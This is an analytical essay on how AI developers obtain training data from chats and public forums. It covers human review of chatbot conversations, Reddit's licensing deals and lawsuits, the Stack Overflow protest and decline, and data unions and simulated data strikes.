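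Other companies use human reviewers too. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review chats, and Constantin reports that this applies to users who switch the setting on, though under the 2025 terms it would be on for any user who never changed it. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information contractors see, but lets them see some of it on projects to personalise its AI. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one Meta user from chats that contractors shared with them.

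404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had already found in 2025 that OpenAI's policies disclosed human review, so the company had not entirely concealed the practice. The criticism is that few users would ever find the disclosure. Two users soon filed a proposed class action, and according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations were.

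### The duty to inform in EDPS v SRB

A European ruling from September 2025 is relevant to how OpenAI should have informed people. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB argued that Deloitte could not work out who had written each comment.

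The Court of Justice held that a body collecting personal data must tell people, at the time of collection, who will receive it. This duty depends on whether the collecting body can identify the people, regardless of whether the recipient can. Constantin applies this reasoning to Project Lily. OpenAI knows whose account a chat came from, so it would owe European users an explanation even if no contractor could recognise them.

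The argument is persuasive, but the case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, so a court would have to extend it to the closely matching provisions of the GDPR. It would also give users only limited protection. A company that clearly announces its use of reviewers has met this particular duty and can keep using them if it has a legal basis, though users who read the notice can at least decide what to type.

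### The Copenhagen dispute

In autumn 2026 a group of scientists had reason to wonder what had happened to their chats. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, had flagged a similar pattern in viruses that infect bacteria.

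Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) recounts that Mestre told The New York Times he was concerned "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts.

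Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The resemblance may also be innocent, since two groups looking through viral DNA could easily notice the same repeats. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of this one.

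Even so, Mestre could not rule out the explanation he feared. The team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. The default had changed during that time. The terms for each chat would depend on its date, whether the account was a consumer or a business one, and how the user had set the training switch. One colleague who left it on could have exposed the whole group's findings.

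The terms also show only what Anthropic was allowed to do, so testing its denial would require records of what it actually trained on. Iruda's users could see somebody's address in a reply, but a scientific idea is harder to trace because it can return in different words or occur to someone else independently. Anthropic can hardly open its records to Mestre if they contain other customers' chats, though an independent auditor could examine them for both sides. Without an auditor, Mestre could either accept Anthropic's denial or stop using Claude. He decided to stop, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

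### Individual choice and limits that nobody can waive

There is a good case for letting users decide whether companies train on their chats, because some mind more than others. A retired teacher who asks Claude about crossword clues may be glad to help improve it, and a ban on training would overrule her without protecting anyone. The improvements can also matter a great deal. Several lawsuits partly blame an earlier, overly flattering version of ChatGPT for users' suicides, and the Project Lily contractors were trying to reduce that flattery. OpenAI could pay people to invent conversations instead, but the writers might not think of those where flattery is dangerous.

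This is an argument for asking people first, which a setting that is on by default does not do. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require an opt-in. Anthropic used one until 2025, which shows that a leading developer can operate that way, although its decision to drop the opt-in suggests that it wanted more data than volunteers supplied. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. Microsoft argues that a wide range of real conversations helps its chatbot with regional languages and cultural references, and speakers of a small language would gain little if hardly any of them opted in. That drawback seems worth accepting for private chats, particularly since a company that needs more conversations in Welsh can advertise for Welsh-speaking volunteers or pay them.

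Polanyi's account supports a stronger measure, a limit that people cannot waive. The ten-hour day was such a limit, and it kept workers who would accept longer hours from putting pressure on the rest. A chatbot's training setting creates very little of this pressure as long as the service is the same either way. A user who leaves training on does not make it harder for another to turn it off. The comparison with the ten-hour day would be much closer if a company reserved its best model for people who shared their chats, or charged everyone else more. Without such incentives, this argument does not justify forbidding adults to share chats about themselves.

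The case is better when a chat concerns other people, such as a sister whose email the user pasted in, because they never had a setting to choose. Lawmakers could require companies to remove identifying details before they train on a chat or show it to a reviewer, whatever setting the user has chosen. Microsoft was the only developer in the Stanford study that said it did something similar, removing names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. Such filters make mistakes, so a maximum retention period would also help. Users could verify compliance with either rule no more easily than Mestre could verify Anthropic's denial, but a regulator with access to a company's systems could check compliance for all its users at once.

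Individual choice is harder to rely on for children, because their ability to make the decision is already in doubt under the law. In 2025 Anthropic accepted no users under 18, Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably treated teenagers' chats like everyone else's.

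A parent in Hawaii sued OpenAI on 13 October 2026 on behalf of two children, aged 12 and 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, and that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". No court has ruled on these claims. If the plaintiffs win, a child's click would have no legal effect, much as Parliament treated a girl's contract to work in a mine. OpenAI would then have to find out which of its users are children, which could require collecting more information about every user.

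## Reddit's licensing deals and paying people for their data

OpenAI and Anthropic can train on what people type to their own chatbots, but a developer that wants posts from another company's forum has to scrape them or buy a licence. Reddit hosts hundreds of thousands of discussion communities, called subreddits, where people usually write under pseudonyms. It has sold licences to its users' posts since 2024, without giving those users a share of the fees, and has sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without a licence.

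### How posts became a licensed product

In February 2024, shortly before it went public, Reddit told investors that it was "in the early stages of monetizing our user base". 404 Media reported that Reddit had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. The same week, Reuters reported that Google would pay $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit's content.

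OpenAI bought a licence later in 2024 for an undisclosed price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already owned 8.7 per cent of Reddit, a stake that Robison (2024) valued at around $435 million. As a shareholder, he stood to gain from anything Reddit earned by selling posts.

Reddit does not own most of what it licenses. Users hold the copyright in their posts, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*. But Reddit's terms give the company a royalty-free licence to use those posts and let other companies use them. This licence is not exclusive, so a user could in theory sell the same comments to another developer, but no developer is likely to negotiate over one person's comments.

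Julien Khaleghy, chief executive of SerpApi, a scraping company that Reddit has sued, defended his company by accusing Reddit of wanting to monetise the writing of people who "posted publicly, freely, and in good faith" (SerpApi, 2026). That is a fair description of Reddit's business, but SerpApi also makes money from the posts, by selling tools that scrape them, and it doesn't pay the writers either.

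### Suing over posts that users own

Reddit holds the copyright only in posts it wrote itself, which number in the tens of thousands, so its lawyers have focused on how companies obtained the rest.

In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped the site to train Claude, in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court and argued that it was really about copyright. That would have helped Anthropic, because American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", which is no defence to breaking a contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court in March 2026, without deciding who should win. She held that Reddit's complaints went beyond copying to include broken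 limits on access, strain on its servers and interference with its privacy promises to users.

In the second suit, Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other firms had taken its posts indirectly, from Google's search results, opening almost three billion pages of results in two weeks. Reddit also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, for allegedly using SerpApi's tool to supply material for its answers.

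American law forbids bypassing a technical barrier that controls access to copyrighted work. Google's SearchGuard sets tests that bots are supposed to fail. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human can read. Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed in July 2026, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

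Reddit's licences helped its case in two ways. Engelmayer accepted that Reddit might have lost money, because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence if it could get the posts through SerpApi. He also relied on specific restrictions in Reddit's agreement with Google. Another judge had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi that same month, partly because Google had not explained what its licences required, but had allowed Google to refile.

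Courts have not settled how much control Reddit has over posts it does not own. In the Perplexity case, Engelmayer dismissed its claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because he thought they were in substance copyright claims. Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about the same kinds of claim against Anthropic. The facts differ, since Anthropic allegedly scraped Reddit directly and Perplexity went through Google, but a higher court may have to reconcile the rulings. Neither judge has decided whether the defendants broke the law.

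If Reddit wins, the damages will go to Reddit. Masnick also warns that barriers aimed mainly at AI companies shut out everybody else. A historian who wants to study a subreddit about unemployment, for example, could not pay what Google pays.

### Forty-six cents a year

Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Google's reported payment of $60 million a year comes to about 46 cents for each of them, and sending each person that amount could easily cost more than 46 cents.

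An equal share is a poor measure of what each person contributed. Many people visit Reddit only to read. If one daily user in twenty wrote anything, dividing the money among the writers would give each about $9. Even then, someone who wrote a careful answer about chemotherapy would get as much as someone who posted a joke. Reddit is also selling nearly two decades of old posts, many of them by people who no longer visit, and including those people would shrink everyone's share.

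Google is also not the only customer. The contracts that Reddit disclosed in 2024 were worth between $68 million and $102 million a year, depending on how long they ran, or 52 to 78 cents for each of today's daily users. Licensing may bring in more now. Reddit reported $48 million of "other revenue" for the third quarter of 2026, a category that includes more than licensing. If all of it came from licences, Reddit would earn $1.47 per daily user a year at that rate.

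These figures measure what Reddit could get from buyers who had some hope of obtaining the same posts for free, not how much the posts improved a model.

Reddit earns far more from advertising than from licensing what its users write. Advertising brought in $847 million in the same quarter, about $6.50 per daily user, or $26 over a year at that rate. This income also depends on users' writing, because without it there would be little on the site to look at.

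This gives Reddit a reason to be careful about which companies it licenses its data to. Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary, which can save people a visit to the site. Bell (2026) reported in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, objected that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit". StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) says The Wall Street Journal had reported that month that Reddit was reconsidering the Google deal. In October Reddit warned that its daily users could drop by more than a tenth in the fourth quarter if visits from search engines kept falling. At current rates, a 2 per cent fall in advertising revenue would cost Reddit more than Google reportedly pays it, though the visitors it is losing are probably worth less to advertisers than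 its regular users.

### What other people's data sells for

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas charted 78 deals for AI training data and described 24 major ones in detail. They worked from announcements, company filings and press reports. Most deals are private, so the published prices may not be typical. They sorted the pricing into five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the buyer pays for | Example | Who receives the money |
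|---|---|---|---|
| Per-unit pricing | Each book, song or minute of video | $5,000 for a HarperCollins book | Author and publisher, half each |
| Aggregate licensing | Access to a whole collection for a period | News Corp's articles, over $250 million for five years | The publisher |
| Service-based pricing | Labelling or cleaning of existing data | Scale AI, a data-labelling company | The company, which pays its labellers |
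| Commissioning | New data made to order | Experts hired through the company Mercor | The experts, by the hour, and Mercor |
| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl's collection of web pages | Nobody |

Reddit's deal with Google is an aggregate licence. Elsewhere in their paper, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas use it as an example of "implicit" exchange, in which people hand over data in return for a free service. Both descriptions are right, because there are two transactions. Users give Reddit their posts in return for a forum, and Reddit then sells access to the posts for cash in a deal the users take no part in.

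Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only seven of the 24 major deals as paying the original creators, but the other 17 did not all leave creators unpaid. Their table gives a plain "no" for only about nine of those and marks others as unclear, partial or not applicable. One of the 24 is the purchase of an entire software company rather than a sale of writing. It is safer to say that creators often get nothing, and that this is usual when a company licenses a large collection made by many people.

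Creators who are paid tend to have made something easy to count or to have someone bargaining for them. A novelist, for example, has a publisher and a contract. Reddit has billions of posts and comments, so Google pays at most a few cents a year for each, roughly what the image library Freepik received per picture. People may receive nothing even for more sensitive data about them. Tempus, a health-data company, licensed anonymised patient and genetic records for $200 million over three years, and the table lists no payment to the patients.

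### Data as labour

In 2013 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined people being paid for their social media posts. In 2018 Arrieta-Ibarra and co-authors proposed treating data as labour and called for unions through which users could bargain over it. Data resembles labour in that one person's posts are worth very little until a company combines them with other people's posts and a lot of computing power, just as a weaver's hour produces cloth only with the mill owner's loom.

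Jonker's business ethics article *Is Data Labor?* compares this proposal with two others. The first treats data as a commodity like oil, with no lasting connection to any particular person, even though the data is about somebody. The second treats data as capital, which would make users investors in the platform who should receive something like shares.

Jonker accepts that most posting does not feel like work. People usually think of work as effortful and necessary, and arguing about a television series on Reddit is neither. He thinks this explains why the proposal sounds strange but does not refute it, because labour law exists mainly to help people who bargain from a weak position. Platform users are in a similar position because they cannot easily leave a forum if everyone they want to talk to is still there, and a service such as email gets harder to leave the longer they use it. Jonker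 therefore recommends exploring laws that would support data unions and data strikes.

On this view, a fair exchange depends on how the parties reached their terms as well as on how much each side gets. This helps in Reddit's case because the sums are so small. Reddit made a profit of $283 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.17 per daily user. If it had paid all of that to its users, hardly anyone's life would have changed, and they already get a site that they evidently like. Judged by money alone, the exchange does not look very unfair, but it looks worse if we ask what people agreed to. Someone who joined in 2010 to ask about a divorce wanted advice, and could not have bargained over the price of their posts as training data for a language model.

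The comparison with labour has limits. A mill hand had little bargaining power largely because she needed wages to eat, whereas most people could give up Reddit without hardship. Exceptions include a patient whose only support group for a rare disease is a subreddit. If users went on strike, developers would also still have the posts they had already copied, and Stack Overflow users found that even removing posts from a site is hard.

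Reddit's users may have more power as an audience than as suppliers of data. Advertising makes up about 95 per cent of the company's revenue, so if all users stayed away for a week, Reddit would notice the lost advertising long before Google noticed the missing posts. A data union would probably do best to threaten both the advertising revenue and the supply of data.

### Whether a price makes things worse

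A follower of Polanyi could object that paying people for their posts would complete the commodification. A man who explains on a subreddit how he stopped drinking is now mostly trying to help a stranger. If Reddit paid him for each post, he would have a reason to write more of them, to choose whatever subjects developers wanted, and perhaps to have a chatbot do the writing. His posts would then be produced for sale, making them ordinary commodities by Polanyi's definition. This would not help the stranger, who wants to hear from someone who really did stop drinking. Developers would lose too, because they value Reddit largely as a record of people talking to one another.

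The objection is persuasive against paying people per post, but weaker against an equal yearly dividend. The dividend would not reward anyone for writing more, although some people would surely open extra accounts to collect it more than once.

Supporters of payment reply that taking the posts without paying is worse. Google pays Reddit for them whether or not the man gets a share, so leaving him out lets Reddit keep his part of the money and doesn't keep his story off the market. A developer that gets posts for free also has no reason to take fewer of them. Polanyi's own proposals for protecting workers did not include abolishing their wages.

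The reply seems right for posts that Reddit already sells. It is much less convincing for private messages, because paying people for them would encourage a trade that lawmakers could still prevent.

Making companies pay afterwards may not discourage them from using work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had used without authorisation. That was about $3,000 a book, less than the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins's buyer agreed to pay. The settlement also required Anthropic to delete data, so the two deals are not equivalent, but a developer comparing the prices would not conclude that it should always ask first.

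### What the money would protect

Payment would give users some of the income from their posts. If Reddit divided the money according to use, it would have to record which posts each developer had taken, and users could then find out which developers had taken theirs. A union might obtain further conditions, such as a ban on certain uses.

However, wages did not protect the mill hands of the 1830s from a fourteen-hour day. Similarly, 46 cents would not help the man on the subreddit if his employer recognised him. It would also do nothing for his wife, whose reaction to his drinking he describes in the post. A higher price might lead people who badly needed the money to disclose more, though data externalities would tend to keep the price low.

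Reddit requires its licensed partners to delete posts that users remove, which scrapers have not promised to do, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). This requirement is probably worth more to a user than a share of the licence fee. Loeb & Loeb report that Engelmayer found that the ability to delete posts helps people write candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health, and that Reddit's reputation could suffer if scrapers undermined that ability.

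Reddit has a commercial interest in defending deletion, because the argument helps it keep out companies that have not paid. Landowners likewise supported the Ten Hours Bill partly to protect their rents, and mill workers still got shorter days. But the man is not a party to Reddit's contract with Google, so he probably cannot enforce the deletion term, and Reddit could give it up for a higher fee. The term is also unlikely to help him once a developer has trained a model on his post. A legal duty to honour deletions, which the GDPR's right to erasure partly provides in Europe, would apply to scrapers as well as licensed partners, and Reddit could not bargain it away.

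## Stack Overflow users' attempt to withdraw their answers

In May 2024, some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, tried to withdraw their answers in protest at the site's deal with OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended the users. Reddit takes nearly the opposite position, requiring its licensed partners to delete whatever its users delete.

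### The protest and the licence

The deal gave OpenAI access to feedback from developers and to Stack Overflow's API, which lets software request posts in bulk, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. The archive held more than 59 million questions and answers, according to the companies' announcement, OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*.

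Some users deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. One who had changed their highest-rated answers said that moderators reversed the changes within an hour and suspended the account for seven days, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. On Server Fault, a sister site, the moderator yagmoth555 wrote that staff had told moderators to suspend people for 30 days at the first offence, without warning, because restoring so many posts takes a long time.

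The licence on users' answers favoured Stack Overflow. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) explains that users publish their posts under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. This licence, which the author cannot revoke, lets anyone copy and adapt an answer, even commercially, if they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. The site's own terms also make contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow", according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*.

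The protesters' best legal argument was probably that a chatbot trained on thousands of answers does not normally credit the people who wrote them. But that argument depends on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of the answers, and it would not entitle anyone to remove a post from the site.

The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reported that moderators defended restoring deleted answers by arguing that posts are part of a collective work. This argument is fairly persuasive for programming answers. Other users have often corrected and commented on them, and deleting one hurts a stranger who has the same error message and nothing to do with OpenAI. The argument would be much less persuasive for a Reddit post about someone's drinking.

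Deleting the answers would have done little to OpenAI in any case, because copies were already public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses the site's entire history up to June 2023, some 58 million posts, downloaded from the Internet Archive. Anyone else could have downloaded the same posts almost a year before the protest. The Server Fault moderator also pointed to such copies, and referred protesters to the company's form for data protection requests instead. That route has limits too, because the right to erasure covers only personal data, and an answer about sorting a list may contain none once the company removes the author's name.

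### How far posting fell

People were already posting much less on Stack Overflow by then. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wanted to know how much of the fall was due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were about mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, Segmentfault, which serve countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

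Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so the effect of a holiday that reduces posting everywhere cancels out. The method assumes all five sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT, and they had done so in the months before its release.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. Relative to the comparison sites, posting was 15 per cent lower on average over the 25 weeks after ChatGPT's release, and about 25 per cent lower by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25 per cent as a minimum, because some people on those sites were also using ChatGPT. Questions alone fell by about 10 per cent on average, and the evidence for that fall was weaker.

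ChatGPT was taking over more than beginners' questions. Votes on posts hardly changed, and posting fell by about 15 per cent among users with more than 100 earlier posts, compared with only 8 per cent among first-time posters. Another study, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found a similar overall fall of about 20 per cent within 15 weeks, but a sharp drop among new users. Nobody seems to have explained why the two studies differ on new users.

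The comparison ends in May 2023. After that, good models became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without them. The later figures are therefore plain counts of questions, and they do not separate the effect of AI from other causes:

| Year | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest) | 2,183,926 |
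| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Counts for single months are unreliable. For June 2026, PPC Land gives 1,076 questions, while KIberblick, using a later query, gives 1,705. Both counts exclude deleted questions, so the later one should have been lower. Even the higher figure is less than 1 per cent of the March 2014 peak.

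### Protest and disuse

The protest against the OpenAI deal was not the main cause of the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The number of questions had already dropped by 41 per cent in 2023, the year before the companies announced the deal. The annual totals are too coarse to show whether the protest made any difference in 2024.

Convenience explains more of the decline in the site's use. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). More than 30,000 people took part, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), though programmers who had given up on the site were presumably less likely to answer. The site also had a reputation for rudely closing beginners' questions. KIberblick notes that monthly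 questions had nearly halved between 2014 and ChatGPT's release.

It is hard to tell whether the experts who wrote the answers left because they were dissatisfied or because fewer people were using the site. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reported on research that found expert contributors leaving after AI arrived. Some may have resented training a competitor for free. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest a more ordinary reason, that an answer earns less recognition when fewer people are there to see it.

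Unlike a striker, who intends to come back if the employer gives way, a programmer who asks ChatGPT because it is quicker makes no demand that OpenAI could meet. The programmer also still supplies conversation. Questions that used to appear on a public site, where any developer could collect them, now go into the private logs of one company, which may train on them unless the user has opted out. People leaving Stack Overflow may therefore have strengthened OpenAI against competitors with fewer users, a risk that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also raise.

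### Restrictive associations

Polanyi listed "restrictive associations", alongside protective legislation, among the methods by which society protected itself. Trade unions are the obvious example. To restrict the supply of labour, a union must get its members to refuse work below a certain wage and stop others from taking it. Stack Overflow's protesters could not restrict the supply of their old answers, because other people had copies.

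The site's volunteer moderators had more leverage than the users who tried to withdraw their answers. The moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on AI-generated posts, and the strike ended on 2 August after negotiations. They were withholding labour in the ordinary sense, and there were few enough of them to organise. When moderators stop work, new spam stays on the site, whereas an old answer remains useful after its author leaves.

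### Simulated data strikes

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated what would happen if users withheld data from a service that recommends films. The main dataset held a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In a data strike, people deleted their ratings but kept using the service as guests, while in a boycott they also stopped using it.

The recommender's score was the share of the films people liked that it picked out. For example, if a woman liked five of the films held back for testing, the program chose five films from that set, and it scored four out of five if she had liked four of those. With everyone's ratings, it scored 77.4 per cent. Ranking films by average rating, with no personalisation, scored only 1.4 percentage points less.

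A data strike by 30 per cent of users lowered the score only slightly, to 76.7 per cent, but this removed half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5 per cent reduced the recommender to the level of a method from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that such small differences can be worth a great deal to a company like Netflix. A boycott by 30 per cent lowered the score to 53.9 per cent. Almost all of that drop came from the missing customers, since losing 30 per cent of the hits would by itself have lowered the score to about 54.2 per cent.

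Strikes did less harm to larger services. In a dataset with twenty times as many ratings, a 30 per cent strike removed 37 per cent of the benefit of personalisation, and strikers bore most of that loss. People who had not joined lost only about 4 per cent of the benefit, compared with 25 per cent in the smaller dataset, because somebody with similar tastes had usually stayed.

The effect of a strike also depended on who joined it. When half of the horror fans withheld their ratings, recommendations worsened about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everyone else. A small group can therefore do noticeable damage within its own subject, but it hurts the people most like its members.

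The choice of 30 per cent looks optimistic. It rests on surveys in which 28 to 35 per cent of consumers had ever boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons, but joining one particular campaign is much rarer. The simulation also assumes that strikers can delete their old data and that the company then retrains without it. *Data Leverage* (2020) accepts that the effect of such strikes depends on how well regulations can force companies to retrain or delete their models.

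These results overstate how well a data strike would work against a chatbot. A film service needs a person's own ratings to make good suggestions to that person, so strikers who withdraw their ratings get worse suggestions. A chatbot can explain an error message to someone whose data it has never seen, so a strike could only lower its quality for everyone else, and that effect nearly disappeared in the larger dataset.

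### Withholding text from language models

Later experiments show what happens when language models are trained without some of the available text, although they were not designed to test data strikes. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied websites that use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' bots to stay away. They trained one model on a large collection of educational web pages and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the text. The second model did no worse, averaging 42.8 per cent on ten tests of general knowledge, compared with 42.5 per cent for the first.

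Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average barely changed. They think this is because other sites republish the same articles or report the same facts. After the filtering, 0.267 per cent of the documents still shared a long passage with The New York Times, down from 0.354 per cent, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Opting out did weaken the model in specialised subjects, since adding back text from medical publishers late in training improved its medical knowledge. These were small models with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

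A strike could do more harm if it removed nearly everything on one subject. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, a study of whether developers can keep dangerous skills out of a model by filtering its data. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters after cutting documents about the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of their usual share. The Rust functions it wrote compiled 18 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained on everything.

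They then trained the filtered model on the full collection. It closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 per cent of the training text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After more training, its code compiled 37 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. A union of Rust programmers could learn from this that withholding almost all the text on a subject does real damage, but that the damage is quickly repaired once the text returns. A developer that found the text elsewhere could end the strike without conceding anything.

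### How a data union would bargain

A number of groups that call themselves data unions have appeared in recent years to demand payment for users' data, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*. Suppose the Rust programmers formed one, or set up a cooperative that they owned jointly. It would have to bargain roughly as follows:

1. Members authorise the union to negotiate for them and promise not to sell the same material separately.
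2. The union works out what it can still withhold. This includes future answers and future chats with a chatbot, but not old posts on Stack Overflow.
3. Members vote on their demands, which might be payment, credit for answers or a ban on certain uses.
4. The union offers a developer a licence to new material. If the developer refuses, members turn off training in their chatbot settings and publish their answers where bots cannot reach them.
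5. If the developer agrees, the union checks that it keeps to the terms, and divides any money.

The promise not to sell separately may be the hardest part to keep. Each member's answers are worth little, so a developer could offer a few members slightly more than the union pays, and programmers who never joined could sell freely. The union would also struggle to check whether members were complying. A competition authority might treat the arrangement as a cartel, as nineteenth-century liberals treated unions.

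Union members could put more pressure on a developer by helping its competitors. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, propose that users deliberately give their data to a rival company. Because data can be copied, members can do this without first getting it back from the company they oppose. It is an odd tactic for people who want privacy, though, since it gives their data to one more company.

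EU law gives such a union a recognised form. The Data Governance Act covers intermediaries that help people share data (Council of the EU, 2026), and it expressly includes cooperatives that negotiate terms for their members. Intermediaries may not exploit the data for their own purposes. But the Act does not require developers to negotiate with a cooperative or prevent them from getting similar data elsewhere, so a cooperative has little power over developers that ignore it.

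Only 27 data intermediaries had registered, compared with the 100 to 150 that officials expected, according to *Data Intermediation Services*, a page by the software vendor SealMetrics. The page attributes the shortfall to the burden of registration, which may well have put some organisations off. A simpler explanation, at least for training data, is that developers don't need to pay an intermediary for text they can scrape, or for chats that their own users provide by default.

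In 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to make registration voluntary for data intermediaries. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that only registered providers could use an official EU label. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that this weakens the safeguards that make intermediaries trustworthy. A small cooperative would probably welcome less paperwork, but people deciding whether to give it their chats have good reason to want it supervised. Members of the European Parliament proposed new rules on intermediaries in June 2026, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Neither proposal would give developers a reason to negotiate.

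The journalists at *Le Monde* who won a quarter of their newspaper's AI revenue worked for one company and had an ordinary trade union to negotiate for them. Their employer needed them to write the next day's paper, so their bargaining power did not depend on the value of their old articles. Stack Overflow's users were strangers scattered around the world, and most could stop contributing with no noticeable effect on the site.

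### Bargaining over new conversation

OpenAI could already download Stack Overflow's old posts for free when the two companies made their deal in 2024. It may have wanted legal certainty or a more convenient source, but the deal also gave it access to new posts and to feedback. Stack Overflow says its content is still used to train and improve models. But the site gets only about a thousand new questions a month, so it has little new material to withhold, and PPC Land doubts that this material is worth much as a product.

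New conversations now happen mostly in chatbots, so chatbot users have the leverage that Stack Overflow's users have lost. Turning off a training setting, where a company offers one, is already a data strike of the kind Vincent and colleagues simulated, because the user withholds data but keeps the service. Users lose almost nothing by doing this, but it does the developer almost no harm unless a great many people do it, or a group does it whose conversations are hard to replace.

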